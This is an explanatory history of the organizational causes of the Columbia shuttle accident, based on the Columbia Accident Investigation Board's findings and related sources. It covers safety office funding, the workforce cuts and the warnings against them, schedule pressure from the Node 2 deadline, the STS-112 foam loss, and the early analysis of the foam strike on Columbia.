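Quality managers at Kennedy Space Center discouraged inspectors from rejecting work and told them to help the contractor fix it instead. This gets faults fixed quickly and without a quarrel, but without the record that a formal rejection leaves. NASA was relying more and more on records to judge its contractor, even as its managers discouraged the entries that would have shown where the contractor was going wrong.

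Kennedy had also cancelled the reporting methods that guaranteed a reply to anyone who reported a problem. It replaced them with a contractor-run database that had no deadline for replies. Witnesses told the Board that people had sometimes played inspectors off against each other to get approval for work that had originally failed inspection. The Board also found records showing that parts stamped "ground test only" had flown in space. It said Kennedy's managers were moving their staff towards a "hands-off, eyes-off" approach.

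The Board said these faults were unrelated to the loss of Columbia, though it thought they might contribute to a future accident. It was impressed by the programs that protected workers from injury. United Space Alliance, for example, issued "Time Out" cards that let any employee stop a job that looked dangerous. "If anything, we go overboard on safety" was a common comment in interviews. People at NASA could sincerely believe this about worker safety while the checks on the shuttle itself weakened.

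### How the Program bought its safety work

NASA headquarters set safety policy for the whole agency but left program managers to decide how to carry it out. The shuttle program manager was responsible for the shuttle's safety and had a safety staff of one. He depended mainly on the centers' safety offices and the contractors for the rest of the safety work.

The Shuttle Program paid for shuttle safety work at a center from its own budget, under Integrated Task Agreements that set out the work it wanted. At Johnson, the center's safety office did the work, using staff from its Space Shuttle Division. These staff were center employees, but their jobs depended on the Program continuing to order their work. The Board wrote that the size of a program's budget affected how much safety it could "buy".

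NASA's safety offices got much of their money from the programs they checked. GAO objected to this in 1990 and recommended central funding, but NASA never adopted it. After 1993 the arrangement became harder to defend, because the shuttle program, the offices' main source of money, lost about a third of its budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA had eliminated safety jobs and that careers in safety had lost prestige, but it didn't say how many jobs NASA had cut.

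After the Challenger accident, Kennedy Space Center gathered its safety and quality staff under a director of their own. It later split them up and placed them in the directorate that prepared the shuttle for flight. The Board worried that quality inspectors would become too familiar with the work they were supposed to judge.

At Johnson, one person headed the safety office's Space Shuttle Division for the center and also served as the Program's manager for safety, reliability and quality assurance. Before each launch, the same person organized a safety review on behalf of headquarters. The Board's chart showed this individual in four roles across the center, the Program and headquarters, and the Board called the post a single point of failure.

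### What a challenge would have involved

A safety engineer might have told this division chief, a few weeks before a launch, that NASA had accepted a hazard without testing it. This would not have been unusual, since the Board found many hazard reports that relied on phrases like "based on experience from previous flights".

The chief would first want an analysis of how serious the hazard was. The safety office couldn't do detailed analysis itself, so the chief would have to ask the Program's engineers or contractors for it. In effect, the chief would be asking the Program to pay for a study that might delay its own launch.

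If the Program said no, the chief could raise the hazard in the pre-launch safety review for headquarters. But the Program did not officially recognize that review, and the chief would be reporting on safety work the chief had partly managed. The chief could also speak up in the Program's own meetings, but opposing engineers would almost always have more data.

Headquarters had some power, because its safety office had to sign the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly and could presumably have refused. But it would have needed evidence to refuse, and headquarters got much of its evidence through the division chief, whose office would still need the Program's money the following year.

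The Board thought that cost and schedule pressures could influence safety discussions "easily and unintentionally" under this arrangement. Its chapter on the accident's organizational causes cited no case in which the Program had cut a safety office's money after a disagreement, and GAO hadn't found one in 1990 either. So the evidence shows that safety staff had a reason to hold back, but not how often they did so because of money.

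NASA's waiver records show the lack of independent analysis. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle items as Criticality 1 or 1R and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36 percent of those waivers had gone at least ten years without a review.

There was also less analysis of how the parts of the shuttle might damage each other. United Space Alliance had assigned hazard analysis to Boeing, and from 2001 the Program no longer required Boeing to consider the shuttle as a whole, so Boeing studied the hazards of each subsystem separately. This approach can miss hazards such as a piece of the external tank hitting the orbiter's wing. NASA had an older report on debris strikes, but the Board judged it useless for making decisions. No single office in the Program was responsible for assessing the total risk.

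### How the Navy and the Air Force did it

The Board compared NASA with three organizations that it thought handled dangerous technology well. All three were independent of the people who had to meet budgets and launch dates, though in different ways.

Naval Reactors is a joint organization of the Navy and the Department of Energy, responsible for the nuclear propulsion of American warships. The fleet has to operate its ships within limits set by a separate division of Naval Reactors. The engineers in charge of the technical rules are also responsible for safety, and a program manager who wants an exception has to persuade someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. The director serves for at least eight years, which is longer than most budget disputes last. Leaders are expected to look for dissent, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, management has to examine it critically itself.

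The Navy started SUBSAFE, its program for preventing submarines from flooding, two months after losing the USS Thresher in 1963. A program manager who wants to relax a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from the organization responsible for the technical rules and from a separate organization that verifies compliance. The Navy grants few exceptions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressures, whereas NASA's shuttle manager had to balance cost, schedule and safety.

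The Aerospace Corporation, which the government funds, checks rockets for the Air Force. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories and analysts. Its engineers follow a rocket from the design requirements to the post-flight review, and before launch they send the Air Force a letter stating that they have independently verified that it is ready. They can therefore contradict a contractor with their own calculations, an ability NASA's safety offices lacked. According to the Board, the corporation faced no cost or schedule pressure.

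The structures of these organizations are more useful as evidence than their safety records. Naval Reactors had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, while the shuttles had spent about three years in orbit. These totals are hard to compare because a reactor runs steadily for years, while a shuttle faces most of its danger during launch and reentry.

The Aerospace Corporation's figures are also hard to interpret. The Board gave a failure rate of 2.9 percent for rockets the corporation verified, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial rockets, and credited the corporation's checks with much of the difference. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the age of their designs. The shuttle had failed on two of its 113 flights, or 1.8 percent, which is lower than either rate. But NASA spent far more on each flight and had to bring its crews home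 alive, so the lower rate does not show that its system was the best of the three.

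## Who warned that the cuts had gone too far, and what came of it?

NASA's own safety advisers and an engineer at Kennedy began raising serious objections to the shuttle cuts in 1995, but the agency kept cutting until December 1999. By then its studies had found that staff were overworked, and two close calls had occurred during one shuttle launch.

### The case for the early cuts

In 1994, there was decent evidence that the cuts were harmless. That December, the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress chartered to advise on how government agencies run, reviewed the shuttle's costs. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Academy found that NASA had saved money mainly through efficiencies and consolidations, which did not significantly affect what the program could do. The Board also quoted a 1994 budget analysis that called the early reductions a "healthy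 tightening up".

This fits GAO's finding that some of the early savings were painless. When Goldin dismissed safety warnings that year, he was not obviously wrong about the cuts NASA had made so far. But the Academy could judge only those cuts, and the shuttle workforce fell by nearly 8,000 more between 1995 and 2002.

In early 1995, a NASA workforce review concluded that another 5,900 jobs could be cut without compromising safety. The review was weaker evidence because it was a forecast and came from an agency that needed the savings. O'Connor, then the shuttle's director, briefed Goldin on it on 14 February. Five years later, NASA's leaders accepted that the staff cuts had gone too far.

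### Objections in 1995 and 1996

When Kraft released his committee's report in March 1995, he said the savings were achievable "with no impact to the safe and successful operation of the Shuttle system". The Safety Panel replied in May that the committee's assumption that the shuttle was mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". The panel thought the shuttle might never be mature enough for NASA to freeze the design completely.

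The Panel also objected that Kraft's committee had dismissed honest reservations by portraying the people who held them as partners in an unneeded "safety shield" conspiracy. It called this "extremely callous", since one more accident would end the program. If the Panel was right about the committee, NASA was taking advice from people who saw many safety objections as self-protection.

NASA accepted the committee's advice and in August invited companies to bid for the single operations contract. The Panel had no power to prevent this. Its governing law, printed at the front of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report* (1996), let it review plans and advise the Administrator, who also appointed its members. The Board later described the Panel as independent "but often not very influential".

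On 25 August 1995, José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that the biggest threat to shuttle crews since the Challenger disaster was under way at NASA. At Kennedy, a contractor engineering team and a government one checked each other's work, and Garcia thought NASA was about to dismantle this arrangement to save money. He conceded that it was expensive, but considered it the main reason for the shuttle's success compared with other launch vehicles. He wrote that anyone without a hidden agenda or a fear of losing his job would admit that removing it would affect safety.

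The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Garcia's bosses had dismissed his concerns and that he felt he had no choice but to go public. NASA did answer him in writing, but Garcia rejected the answer in a second letter, arguing that NASA could not ensure safe flights without taking part in its contractors' daily work. He wanted Kennedy, not headquarters, to decide how many people Kennedy needed. He sent copies of the letter to Fred Gregory at the headquarters safety office and to several shuttle managers.

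Garcia argued largely from experience, and he belonged to the workforce that NASA was shrinking, so his bosses had some reason to discount what he said. They could have discounted almost anyone who knew enough about preparing a shuttle to object for the same reasons. Three months after his letter, NASA chose United Space Alliance for the contract. The number of civil servants working on the shuttle at Kennedy fell from 1,018 in 1995 to 613 in 1999.

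After the Columbia accident, IFPTE (2003), an engineers' union that opposed contracting out government work, collected some of the critics' earlier statements. John Pike, a space policy analyst, had predicted that people would see Kraft's recommendations as "the turning point that led to the next shuttle accident". John Young, an Apollo astronaut, had warned that cutting staff adds a lot of risk "because you just work people too hard".

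O'Connor also resigned over safety, in early 1996, but he objected to moving the shuttle's management to Houston rather than to the staff cuts. A year earlier, he had presented the review that supported those cuts. Goldin had heard his objections to the move, but O'Connor lost the argument.

Clinton asked for an outside opinion on the streamlining of the shuttle program, and NASA assigned the task to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. It is unclear whether Garcia's letter prompted the request. The Panel did not object to the new contract itself, but from 1996 on it regularly warned that the program was losing critical skills and had too few young engineers.

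Roy Bridges, Kennedy's director, also thought the cuts were too deep. He threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the downsizing of his civil service staff, particularly those who worked on safety. The Board cited his March 2003 testimony for this but did not date the threat. Kennedy's shuttle civil service staff stopped shrinking after 1999 but never recovered, and stood at 615 in 2002. Bridges may have helped to stop the decline, but NASA stopped downsizing in general at about that time, so we can't tell from the numbers whether he did.

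### Two close calls on one launch

Columbia launched on mission STS-93 in July 1999. Five seconds after liftoff, a power fluctuation knocked out two of the computers that controlled the main engines, a primary on one engine and a backup on another. The remaining computers kept the engines running. Engineers later found that a wire had arced against the rough head of a screw.

The second problem was in one of the engines. A pin that technicians had used to plug an oxygen injector shot out and punctured three cooling tubes in the nozzle. The engine leaked fuel, and the shuttle ran low on liquid oxygen, so its engines shut down 0.15 seconds early. Columbia still completed its mission.

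NASA inspected the other shuttles, found similar wiring damage in every one and grounded the fleet. Joseph Rothenberg, the head of space flight at headquarters, asked Henry McDonald, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, to lead a review by experts from NASA, industry, universities and the military. McDonald said in *Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003* that NASA told the team to recommend improvements "without regard to cost" and that Goldin urged him to "leave no stone unturned". Goldin had been much less receptive five years earlier.

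NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000), published in March, found that both failures had come from problems that predated the flight. The wire had probably been damaged four or five years earlier. Pins had come loose on 19 earlier occasions without rupturing a nozzle, and the shuttle program had come to treat pinning an injector as a standard repair. The team called this attitude "success-engendered safety optimism", which is close to what Vaughan meant by the normalization of deviance.

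The team traced much of the trouble to staffing. Some important technical areas were "one-deep", meaning that only one person had the necessary knowledge. Nobody else could check that person's work, or take it over if they fell ill or retired. During the inspection of the fleet's wiring, NASA had been so short of specialists that it used quality inspectors with no wiring experience for critical checks. The team wanted NASA to fill these gaps mainly with its own employees, not contractors.

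Tight budgets also limited how well engineers could investigate faults, which reduced what NASA knew about the shuttle's condition. People who maintained the shuttle's electronics told the team that they had very little funding for detailed failure analysis and could do no more once the year's money ran out. The team found that NASA was too ready to grant waivers or classify faults as "unexplained anomalies" so that equipment could fly again.

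The team was "very concerned" that a desire to cut costs was eroding NASA's management of risk. It pointed to cuts in safety staff, more self-inspection by contractors and the move from oversight to insight. It wanted NASA to restore the safety office to "its previous role of an independent oversight body", instead of using it as a "safety auditor". That earlier role may have been less independent than the team implied, since projects already paid for most of the safety offices' work in 1990.

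The team praised the skill and dedication of the shuttle workforce and noted that NASA had made large savings without a major incident. It acknowledged that most of the government inspections NASA had dropped duplicated other inspections or tests. But it thought it was worth having a second person check the work, because people make mistakes even when the first inspection is sound.

### What NASA did about the review

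NASA acted on some of the findings before the team finished its report, strengthening quality assurance at Kennedy among other steps. *Statement of Mr. Joseph H. Rothenberg* says the team "fully endorsed" further shuttle flights once NASA had dealt with its immediate recommendations.

The team had set a less demanding test for the next flight. It thought that flight should carry less risk than, for example, STS-93, which had two close calls during launch. It judged that NASA's wiring repairs and a ban on pinned injectors had probably achieved this.

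McDonald's review team looked mainly at the orbiter because it had little time. It suggested that another independent group might need to examine the parts it had not studied in depth, including the external tank, whose foam would strike Columbia three years later. No one can know whether a second review would have caught the foam problem, but McDonald's team had been good at spotting faults that NASA had come to accept.

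The team noticed that its findings on the workforce resembled those the Safety Panel had been reporting for years, and was concerned that the problems remained despite the Panel's advice. In 2003, the Board found that NASA had not restored the safety office's independence.

### The auditors count the gaps

GAO was examining the shuttle's staffing at the same time, at the request of a Senate committee. On 22 March 2000, two weeks after the date on McDonald's report, Li, an associate director at GAO, gave senators the early results in *Human Capital Challenges Require Management Attention* (Li, 2000). Li reported that 30 of the 87 critical systems areas at Kennedy had only one qualified person. Those 30 areas included the range safety systems and the electrical systems of the boosters and the external tank.

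Many of the warnings came from NASA's own studies. One, from November 1999, found that Kennedy's shuttle processing staff had the "minimum" workforce for daily business, even at a low flight rate. NASA had expected its operations contractor to take over the mandatory inspections, and many NASA inspectors had left before the agency realized it still needed to do a substantial number itself.

Another study found that employees were giving up leave, missing required training and visiting counselors more often. Across NASA's Office of Space Flight, people over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by more than two to one. Six years earlier, the younger group had been larger. The shift was a predictable result of combining a hiring freeze with voluntary departures.

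GAO's *Human Capital and Safety Upgrade Challenges Require Continued Attention* (August 2000) listed 26 areas in which the shuttle program was short of skills. These included safety, quality and reliability engineering, the specialties responsible for checking everyone else's work. GAO also criticized NASA's leaders for emphasizing cuts while NASA's own studies were showing the harm. It made no recommendations because the President had just ordered all agencies to include staffing goals in their plans.

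### Hiring without growth

NASA ended the shuttle program's downsizing in December 1999 and planned to add 95 full-time positions in fiscal year 2000 and another 278 in 2001. *Update on NASA's Progress in Revitalizing the Shuttle Workforce* (Li, 2001) reports that by July 2001 the agency had brought in 191 new hires and 33 transfers and assigned them to areas such as avionics, software and project engineering.

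The additions to the shuttle workforce were a real change, but they didn't quite make up for departures. The Board's table lists 1,777 civil servants working on the shuttle in 1999 and 1,759 in 2001. If NASA added 224 people and ended up with 18 fewer, around 240 must have left or moved to other work over roughly the same period.

GAO noted that training a new engineer could take two years or more, and experienced colleagues had to do it on top of their own work. Li told the Senate in September 2001 that some critical areas were still understaffed and that the downsizing was still causing stress. At the same hearing, NASA's William Readdy testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

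The workload turned out lighter than GAO had feared. NASA had planned nine flights for fiscal year 2001 but flew seven, and it flew only four in 2002. But the Safety Panel grew more worried. In its report for 2001, the Panel warned that inadequate budgets could harm safety. According to IFPTE, the Panel's chairman, Richard Blomberg, told a House subcommittee in April 2002 that he was voicing the Panel's "strongest safety concern" in his 15 years with it.

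Columbia's breakup less than ten months later doesn't prove that the warnings about staffing were right. In 1989, before the workforce cuts, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had put the shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 percent. At 98 percent, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the 88 flights after Challenger was about 83 percent. Reviewers found better evidence for the warnings before the accident, such as inspections that NASA no longer had the staff to do and faults that it couldn't afford to investigate.

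### What staff could have learned

Goldin ridiculed safety objections in public, and Garcia said he went public because his bosses had brushed him aside. McDonald's team told NASA that its workforce had received a "conflicting message" from managers, who said that cost and schedule must never compromise safety but also pressed for fewer staff, lower costs and more flights. The team also thought that NASA could communicate problems better from the shop floor up to the Program.

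The idea that engineers saw all this and decided to keep quiet is an inference. Stress figures and staffing counts can't confirm it without evidence from people who had a concern and didn't raise it. An engineer in 2000 might even have concluded that concerns were worth raising, since NASA had grounded its shuttles over damaged wiring, given McDonald a free hand and started hiring again.

The Panel, Garcia and O'Connor all based their warnings on judgment, and NASA overruled them. It changed course after a launch had gone wrong and its own staff surveys had found signs of harm. NASA told GAO that the stress indicators were critical evidence for hiring more people. An engineer could reasonably have concluded that NASA would act on damage it could measure but was unlikely to change a decision in response to a warning without such evidence.

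## How did a space station deadline put pressure on shuttle workers?

While NASA was rebuilding its shuttle workforce, it also took on a deadline of 19 February 2004 for the Space Shuttle Program to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station. During 2002, managers cut tests and inspections to try to meet that date, but by December they still expected to miss it.

### Where the date came from

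When President George W. Bush took office in January 2001, the station was $4 billion over its projected budget. His first budget limited the American part to a reduced design called "U.S. Core Complete", with room for a crew of three. Node 2 was the last piece of that design, and Europe and Japan needed it to attach their laboratories.

Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House budget office, presented the plan to Congress in May 2001. It cut the flights needed to reach this stage from 36 to 30 and freed about $1 billion by cancelling unfinished parts. O'Keefe warned that NASA's credibility with the White House and Congress was at stake.

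At the budget office's request, Goldin set up a task force under Thomas Young to examine how NASA managed the station. Young's group criticized NASA's management in November 2001 and suggested saving money by limiting the shuttle to four flights a year. NASA accepted the lower rate, and the Program calculated that it could still launch Node 2 by 19 February 2004.

Young also proposed a two-year test of NASA's credibility, which became known as the "performance gate". If NASA had managed the station well by the fall of 2003, the station could grow beyond the reduced design; otherwise, construction of the American part would stop at that design. O'Keefe told Congress that the administration would adopt the idea, and a week later Bush nominated him to run NASA. The decision on the station would come a few months before Node 2's launch, which may help explain why NASA watched the launch date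 so closely more than a year ahead.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the launch date was, by all accounts, realistic and achievable when NASA chose it. Managers worried less about meeting the date than about whether four flights a year could carry enough crew and supplies. They also assumed they could postpone the launch if necessary.

### How the spare days ran out

Before the station, NASA could fly most shuttle missions in any order, so if one was late, another could go first. But station parts had to go up in a fixed sequence, and flights had to fit around the schedules of Russian spacecraft. One worker told the Board that a one-week delay could grow into a couple of months. Cargo space was also tight, so planners moved a crew change off one flight to make room. The projected stay for station crews rose to 205 days or more, over the agreed limit of 180.

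In the summer of 2002, technicians doing routine maintenance on the shuttle Discovery found faults that led NASA to ground the whole fleet. Columbia was then four weeks from launching on STS-107, the science mission that would be its last. The Board thought NASA handled the faults well, but the Program used up the rest of its schedule margin.

Discovery was also due to spend another 17 months in maintenance, so Atlantis and Endeavour had to alternate on five station flights in a row. To reduce the load on those two orbiters, managers decided in August to modify Columbia for a station flight in the fall of 2003, although it couldn't carry as much cargo as the others. The work would begin as soon as Columbia returned from STS-107, so a delay to that mission could now delay the station too.

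By September, managers knew they could not meet the existing schedule. According to the Board, the station and shuttle programs proposed new launch dates, including mid-March for Node 2. But the e-mail announcing the changes gave new dates for four earlier flights and kept Node 2 at 19 February, which left even less time between the last flights before the deadline.

The Board counted ten flights in less than 16 months, though the period was slightly longer than that if the first of the ten was STS-112, which launched on 7 October 2002. Either way, NASA needed to fly about seven missions a year to meet a date it had calculated by assuming four a year. The last four of the ten flights were due between 2 October 2003 and 19 February 2004. The Board compared the work this schedule would have required to the effort just before the Challenger accident, when NASA had four shuttles in service and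 no station to assemble.

### What the December 2002 charts showed

The managers of the two programs briefed O'Keefe every month, and their December 2002 charts survive. The station manager's chart showed the schedule margin for Node 2 from mid-2001 onward. The table below lists each change in that margin, counting each month of delay as 30 days.

| Change | Days lost or regained | Margin afterwards (days) |
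|---|---|---|
| Starting margin | | 45 |
| Testing at Kennedy grows | −22.5 | 22.5 |
| Delivery of Node 2 from Italy slips | −52.5 | −30 |
| NASA reduces test preparations and the scope of system tests | +52.5 | 22.5 |
| Delivery slips again | −90 | −67.5 |
| NASA reduces testing again and does more tasks in parallel | +67.5 | 0 |
| Delivery slips a third time | −37.5 | −37.5 |
| NASA does still more in parallel and runs some tests in three shifts | +37.5 | 0 |

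NASA regained 157.5 days in total, 120 of them through steps that included less testing of the station module. Some of those tests may have been unnecessary. But the same chart showed that delivery would probably slip another two months, and it listed reducing testing further as one way to cope.

Shuttle managers had found time in similar ways. Their chart showed that they had postponed a structural inspection of Atlantis to its ninth flight, reduced structural inspection requirements, and deferred other requirements. Endeavour, which was to carry Node 2, had no spare processing days left on any of its three remaining flights before the deadline. Its reserves included holidays that staff could work through and six days to return the shuttle to Florida if it had to land in California. NASA had already given up those six days for one of Endeavour's flights, so bad weather at Kennedy could have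 delayed everything after that flight.

The managers allowed for a 15-day delay to each of Endeavour's three flights, or 45 days in all. Delays on the station side might add as many as 14 more. In their summary chart, the managers told O'Keefe that Node 2 would most probably launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004, one to two months late, but that the target "remains 2/19/04".

Cowing explained that NASA often kept working towards a date it doubted, to get everything as close to ready as possible, and moved the date once it knew what was causing the delay. This is fairly harmless if it only wastes some effort. But NASA was also dropping tests and inspections, and the Board concluded that managers were slowly accepting more risk for a schedule they probably couldn't meet. Young's task force had warned NASA that same month of "significant risk" in the Node 2 schedule.

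### How the date reached the staff

More than half the slides in the monthly briefings were typically about Node 2's schedule margin. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver with a clock counting down to 19 February 2004. Employees found the screensaver funny because they didn't think NASA could make the date, but it reminded them how much headquarters cared about the deadline.

The deadline also affected daily work. Kennedy's processing team had to work through the 2002 winter holidays and would probably have to again in 2003. NASA approved a third shift, which from March 2003 would add eight days of margin to each of Endeavour's last two flights before the deadline. Kennedy was short of room, since Discovery occupied one of its three processing buildings. Columbia would have to move in and out of one of the remaining two several times to make way for the other shuttles. These moves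 were slow and delicate and could go wrong, and there would often be no spare day between them.

In Houston, seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's last flight. Five of them were due to work on the next mission, and three were due to work on each of the next three missions, which left them little time to recertify. The Board thought managers were either willing to accept the lapses or too busy to notice them.

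Staff who found an extra day of margin were praised. The Board wrote that nobody at NASA wanted to be the one to say, "We can't make that date." It attributed this to a "can-do" culture that had also helped NASA succeed. Gehman gave another reason in testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), saying that the engineers were all funded by the shuttle program and were "not going to tell their boss that he is in trouble". He was answering a question about why NASA had not been skeptical enough about foam, and he gave no example of an engineer who had stayed silent for that reason. Pride in finding a way to meet the date could have kept people quiet even if they did not fear for their funding.

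### Was the pressure undue?

The Board thought that ambitious schedules were often a sign of a healthy institution, but it asked whether there had been undue pressure to hold the Node 2 date. Senior managers said there definitely had not, while the workforce described considerable pressure, and some people had begun to worry about safety. According to Cowing, Gehman said in September 2003 that every manager had denied the pressure and every worker had reported a lot of it. He called this "a complete miscommunication as to what the truth was".

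The Board judged that the weight of the evidence supported the workers' account of the pressure. Its report quotes unnamed employees. One couldn't see why NASA was marching towards an arbitrary date "at all costs". Another wasn't convinced that people had enough time to fix problems correctly. A third thought the pressure probably affected decisions "subconsciously", even if nobody wanted it to.

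These interviews are limited evidence because they took place after seven people had died, when any earlier worry would have seemed more important, and because the Board did not publish a count of who said what. Gehman's "every manager" is also stronger than the report's wording, "various members" of upper management. But the managers' own charts are from before the accident, and they show the holiday work, the reduced testing and a target that stayed the same after the forecast changed.

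The managers may still have been sincere. They had assumed from the start that the date could slip, and they had grounded the fleet that summer when they saw a clear danger. A worker at Kennedy giving up a holiday to save a few days had less reason to think the date was flexible. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that some of the pressure on NASA came from the White House and Congress. He also said the shuttle program's manager had gained so much authority that he could trade schedule against safety upgrades.

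The Board recommended that NASA match its flight schedule to its resources and regularly check whether any extra risk it took to meet a deadline was acceptable.

### The foam loss on STS-112

Atlantis launched on STS-112 on 7 October 2002. Thirty-three seconds later, a piece of foam about 12 inches long broke off the external tank and damaged the insulation on part of a booster. The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam over one of the fittings that attach the tank to the orbiter. Foam from the same place hit Columbia's wing three months later.

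The engineers who reviewed the launch photographs recommended classing the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had classed every earlier loss it had noticed from that ramp. That classification would have required NASA to close the problem before the next launch. Program manager Ron Dittemore chaired the meeting that rejected the recommendation. He instead gave the external tank's managers an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix.

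An explanation of why the foam had come off was due on 5 December, although the next mission, STS-113, was scheduled for 10 November. NASA later postponed the due date until after Columbia's planned return from STS-107. It had therefore decided to fly two missions before finding out the cause.

An in-flight anomaly would not necessarily have stopped those flights. NASA launched a shuttle in 1992 with an earlier foam anomaly still open, and after 1997 it flew nine missions with another one open while it tried fixes. After STS-112, however, it made no changes to the tank.

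Managers discussed the foam loss at the STS-113 flight readiness review on 31 October. Jerry Smelser, who managed the external tank project, argued that foam had never endangered a shuttle, that the ramp's design had not changed and that experienced workers had applied the foam. The design had in fact changed, and the workers' experience was poor reassurance because equally experienced people had applied the foam that had just fallen off. His slides put the chance of another loss at "no higher/no lower than previous flights", which was not reassuring either. Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team and had been at the review, called this reasoning "lousy" during Columbia's flight.

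The headquarters safety office made the case for flying look stronger than it was. It estimated a 99 percent chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area, based on one loss among the 122 ramps on the 61 flights since the previous loss it counted. This assumed that the left and right ramps were equally likely to lose foam, although NASA had never seen the right one lose any. The Board later found seven losses from the left ramp on the 72 flights with good enough images, or about one in ten. Even the four losses NASA knew of in October 2002 would have given a rate of nearly 6 percent.

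NASA's head of safety questioned the tank project's case. The participants then agreed to describe foam loss as an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", and they cleared STS-113 to fly. By changing the label, they acknowledged that foam could be dangerous, but this didn't require anyone to address the danger.

It is difficult to say how much the Node 2 date influenced the decision not to classify the foam loss as an anomaly. Managers had watched shuttles come home safely after losing foam for two decades, and might have made the same decision even with months to spare. They also had a more immediate reason to hurry, because STS-113 was to bring home a station crew that would pass its 180-day limit if the launch slipped beyond early December. The Board cited no document or witness showing that anyone rejected the classification to protect the schedule.

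The Board was inconsistent about how confident it was that the schedule affected managers. In one passage it wrote that the crew's return and the countdown to Node 2 were "surely in the back of managers' minds". Its formal finding was more cautious and fits the evidence better. There the Board wrote that the importance of the schedule "may have begun to influence managers' decisions", including those about the STS-112 foam.

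The decision still affected Columbia. Because the foam loss was only an "action", the Program's rules did not require managers to discuss it before the next launches. The documents from Columbia's own flight readiness review contain no discussion of it.

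## What did engineers and safety staff do after the foam hit Columbia?

Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's left wing three times in the first six days of the flight. On the seventh day, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team (the senior managers overseeing the flight), stopped the effort to get them. The engineers carried on without pictures and concluded that they could see no danger to the crew. Safety staff attended the meetings but did not challenge that conclusion.

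### The strike on film

At 9:30 a.m. on Friday, 17 January 2003, the day after the launch, engineers at Marshall who were reviewing the video saw something large hit the left wing. Colleagues at Kennedy soon found the strike on sharper film, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Five camera sites were supposed to follow the shuttle until it was out of sight. Two missed the strike, one lost track of the shuttle, one had a badly maintained lens and was out of focus, and one showed only the top of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought cuts to budgets and camera crews had weakened NASA's ability to film its launches.

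The engineers belonged to the Intercenter Photo Working Group, which had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. That day the group e-mailed a report and a video clip to people across NASA and its contractors. Its chair, Bob Page, also asked for pictures of the wing in orbit.

Program managers were less worried. By late Friday afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, managers from NASA and United Space Alliance had agreed that work on it could wait until after the holiday weekend, but Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

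United Space Alliance had classed the strike as "out of family", meaning outside NASA's previous experience. NASA's procedures then required the engineers analyzing it to become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and Program managers in charge. Instead, they became the Debris Assessment Team, which had no defined duties and no Program managers in charge. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, led the team jointly with Pam Madera of United Space Alliance. The Program told them to report by 24 January and gave them no other guidance.

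### A damage model outside its range

Tiles protected the shuttle's underside from the heat of reentry, and panels of a carbon composite called reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) protected the front edges of the wings. The team didn't know which the foam had hit. Boeing's engineers estimated that the piece was about 20 inches long and had struck at about 510 miles per hour, at an angle of less than 20 degrees. These estimates later proved very accurate.

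To estimate the damage to the tiles, Boeing used a model called Crater. It descended from an equation that Apollo engineers had developed in 1966 for tiny meteoroids:

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

In this equation, p is the depth of the hole, and L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of the debris's speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. The denominator contains the tile's strength and density. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter.

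Engineers had tested Crater only with debris of up to 3 cubic inches, such as small bits of ice. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. The equation was approved only for diameters up to 2 inches, but the analysis for Columbia used 6. The Boeing engineer who ran it had formal training but had used Crater only twice before, and he had doubts about using it for such a large piece. He didn't consult Boeing's more experienced analysts in California, whose work his Houston office had just taken over.

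Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. If that was right, hot gas could burn through the aluminum underneath during reentry. The team discounted the result because Crater had predicted more damage than actually occurred in the tests with small debris, and because it did not account for the dense bottom layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest.

The dense layer was a good reason to expect less damage, although nobody had tested whether it would stop a piece of foam this size. The other reason was much weaker, because an equation that overestimates damage from small debris may underestimate damage from large debris.

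The team analyzed the RCC panels even less thoroughly. It used a similar equation, which engineers had calibrated with small ice projectiles in 1984. The equation predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. Only one of the 15 possible strikes the team considered was on the RCC, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees, exactly the angle of that strike. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but they did no further analysis of the RCC panels on the wing's leading edge, where the foam had in fact hit.

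### Three requests for pictures

The military had equipment that could photograph a shuttle in orbit. A request for its help was supposed to go from the Mission Evaluation Room, the Program's engineering support room, to the Mission Management Team and then to Mission Control. None of the three requests took this route.

Page made the first request for military pictures on 17 January, when he spoke to Wayne Hale, a Program manager at Kennedy who had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to ask for them. Hale agreed to look into it. According to the Board, he contacted the military on 22 January. In a teaching case, NASA (2013) dated this to 20 January, but the Board gave a more detailed account of the calls.

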